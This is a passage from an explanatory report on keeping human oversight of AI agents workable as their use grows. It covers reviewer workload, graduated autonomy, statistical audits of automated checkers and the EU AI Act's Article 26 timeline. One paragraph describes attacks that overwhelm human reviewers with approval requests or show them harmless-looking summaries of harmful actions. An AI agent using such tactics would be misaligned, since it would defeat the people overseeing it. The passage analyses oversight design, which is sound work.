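Firms can also reduce the number of actions that need human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing support for "graduated autonomy", in which the amount of oversight depends on the task's length and stakes. People might review a plan before the agent starts, redirect it partway through, or approve only actions the agent flags as irreversible. Microsoft has similarly argued that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. Amazon's system for building agents lets an operator confirm an action or take control and change its details.

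If the hypothetical firm checks only the irreversible 0.8 percent of calls instead of 73 percent, the load falls by about three-quarters, even though each check takes 24 times as long. To keep the load at nine hours after a fivefold rise in calls, the firm would have to check only 0.16 percent. Limiting agents' permissions could achieve some of that reduction. If a refund agent can pay at most $20 without approval, and the shop can recover payments for a day, a clerk may not need to see most refunds.

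Software can check the rest, as it already does at Anthropic, but people still have to find out how often the software is wrong. This work doesn't have to grow with the number of actions. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen actions that the software allowed and find none harmful, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 allowed actions is harmful. At two minutes per action, the audit takes 100 hours whether the agents took 34,000 actions or 34 million. However, the reviewers have to be able to recognize harmful actions, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million checks.

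Attackers may also target the reviewers. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to wear people down with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Selecting fewer actions for review protects against the flood of requests but makes each summary more important.

More reliable agents would need less correction. Anthropic's staff already intervene less often per session than they did in 2025. But reliability can weaken the remaining checks, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of an agent's correct refunds has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

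Longer tasks have the opposite effect, and it seems they could get much longer. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet in early 2026, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang", but notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, is 16 hours or more. Actions per user could therefore rise quickly if people became willing to let agents run for longer.

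A shortage of reviewers could also slow deployment. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which large gains on single tasks led to smaller gains in finished output, because the work people had to do on the results afterward remained a bottleneck. A firm that insists on careful review would hold its agents back until it had enough reviewers. A firm under pressure to show results could let the agents continue and check less of their work. This seems more likely where managers can see the output but have no measure of the checking, and the shortage of reviewers would then not be visible.

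### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight, but its main oversight duties do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, these rules bind both the organizations that use such systems ("deployers") and the companies that supply them ("providers").

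The EU AI Act's rules for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, which Annex III lists, were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, moved the date to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the changes. The rules for AI in certain regulated products will follow in 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

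Under Article 26, an employer whose agent rejects job applicants will have to name suitable people to oversee it. The article doesn't specify the number of reviewers, a minimum time per check, or how many applications one person can responsibly review in a day. Many common agents will probably fall outside these rules, including the shop's refund agent and most coding agents.

In early December 2026, the duty for high-risk uses was 12 months away. If output tokens among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers kept doubling every four and a half months, they would grow about sixfold in that time.
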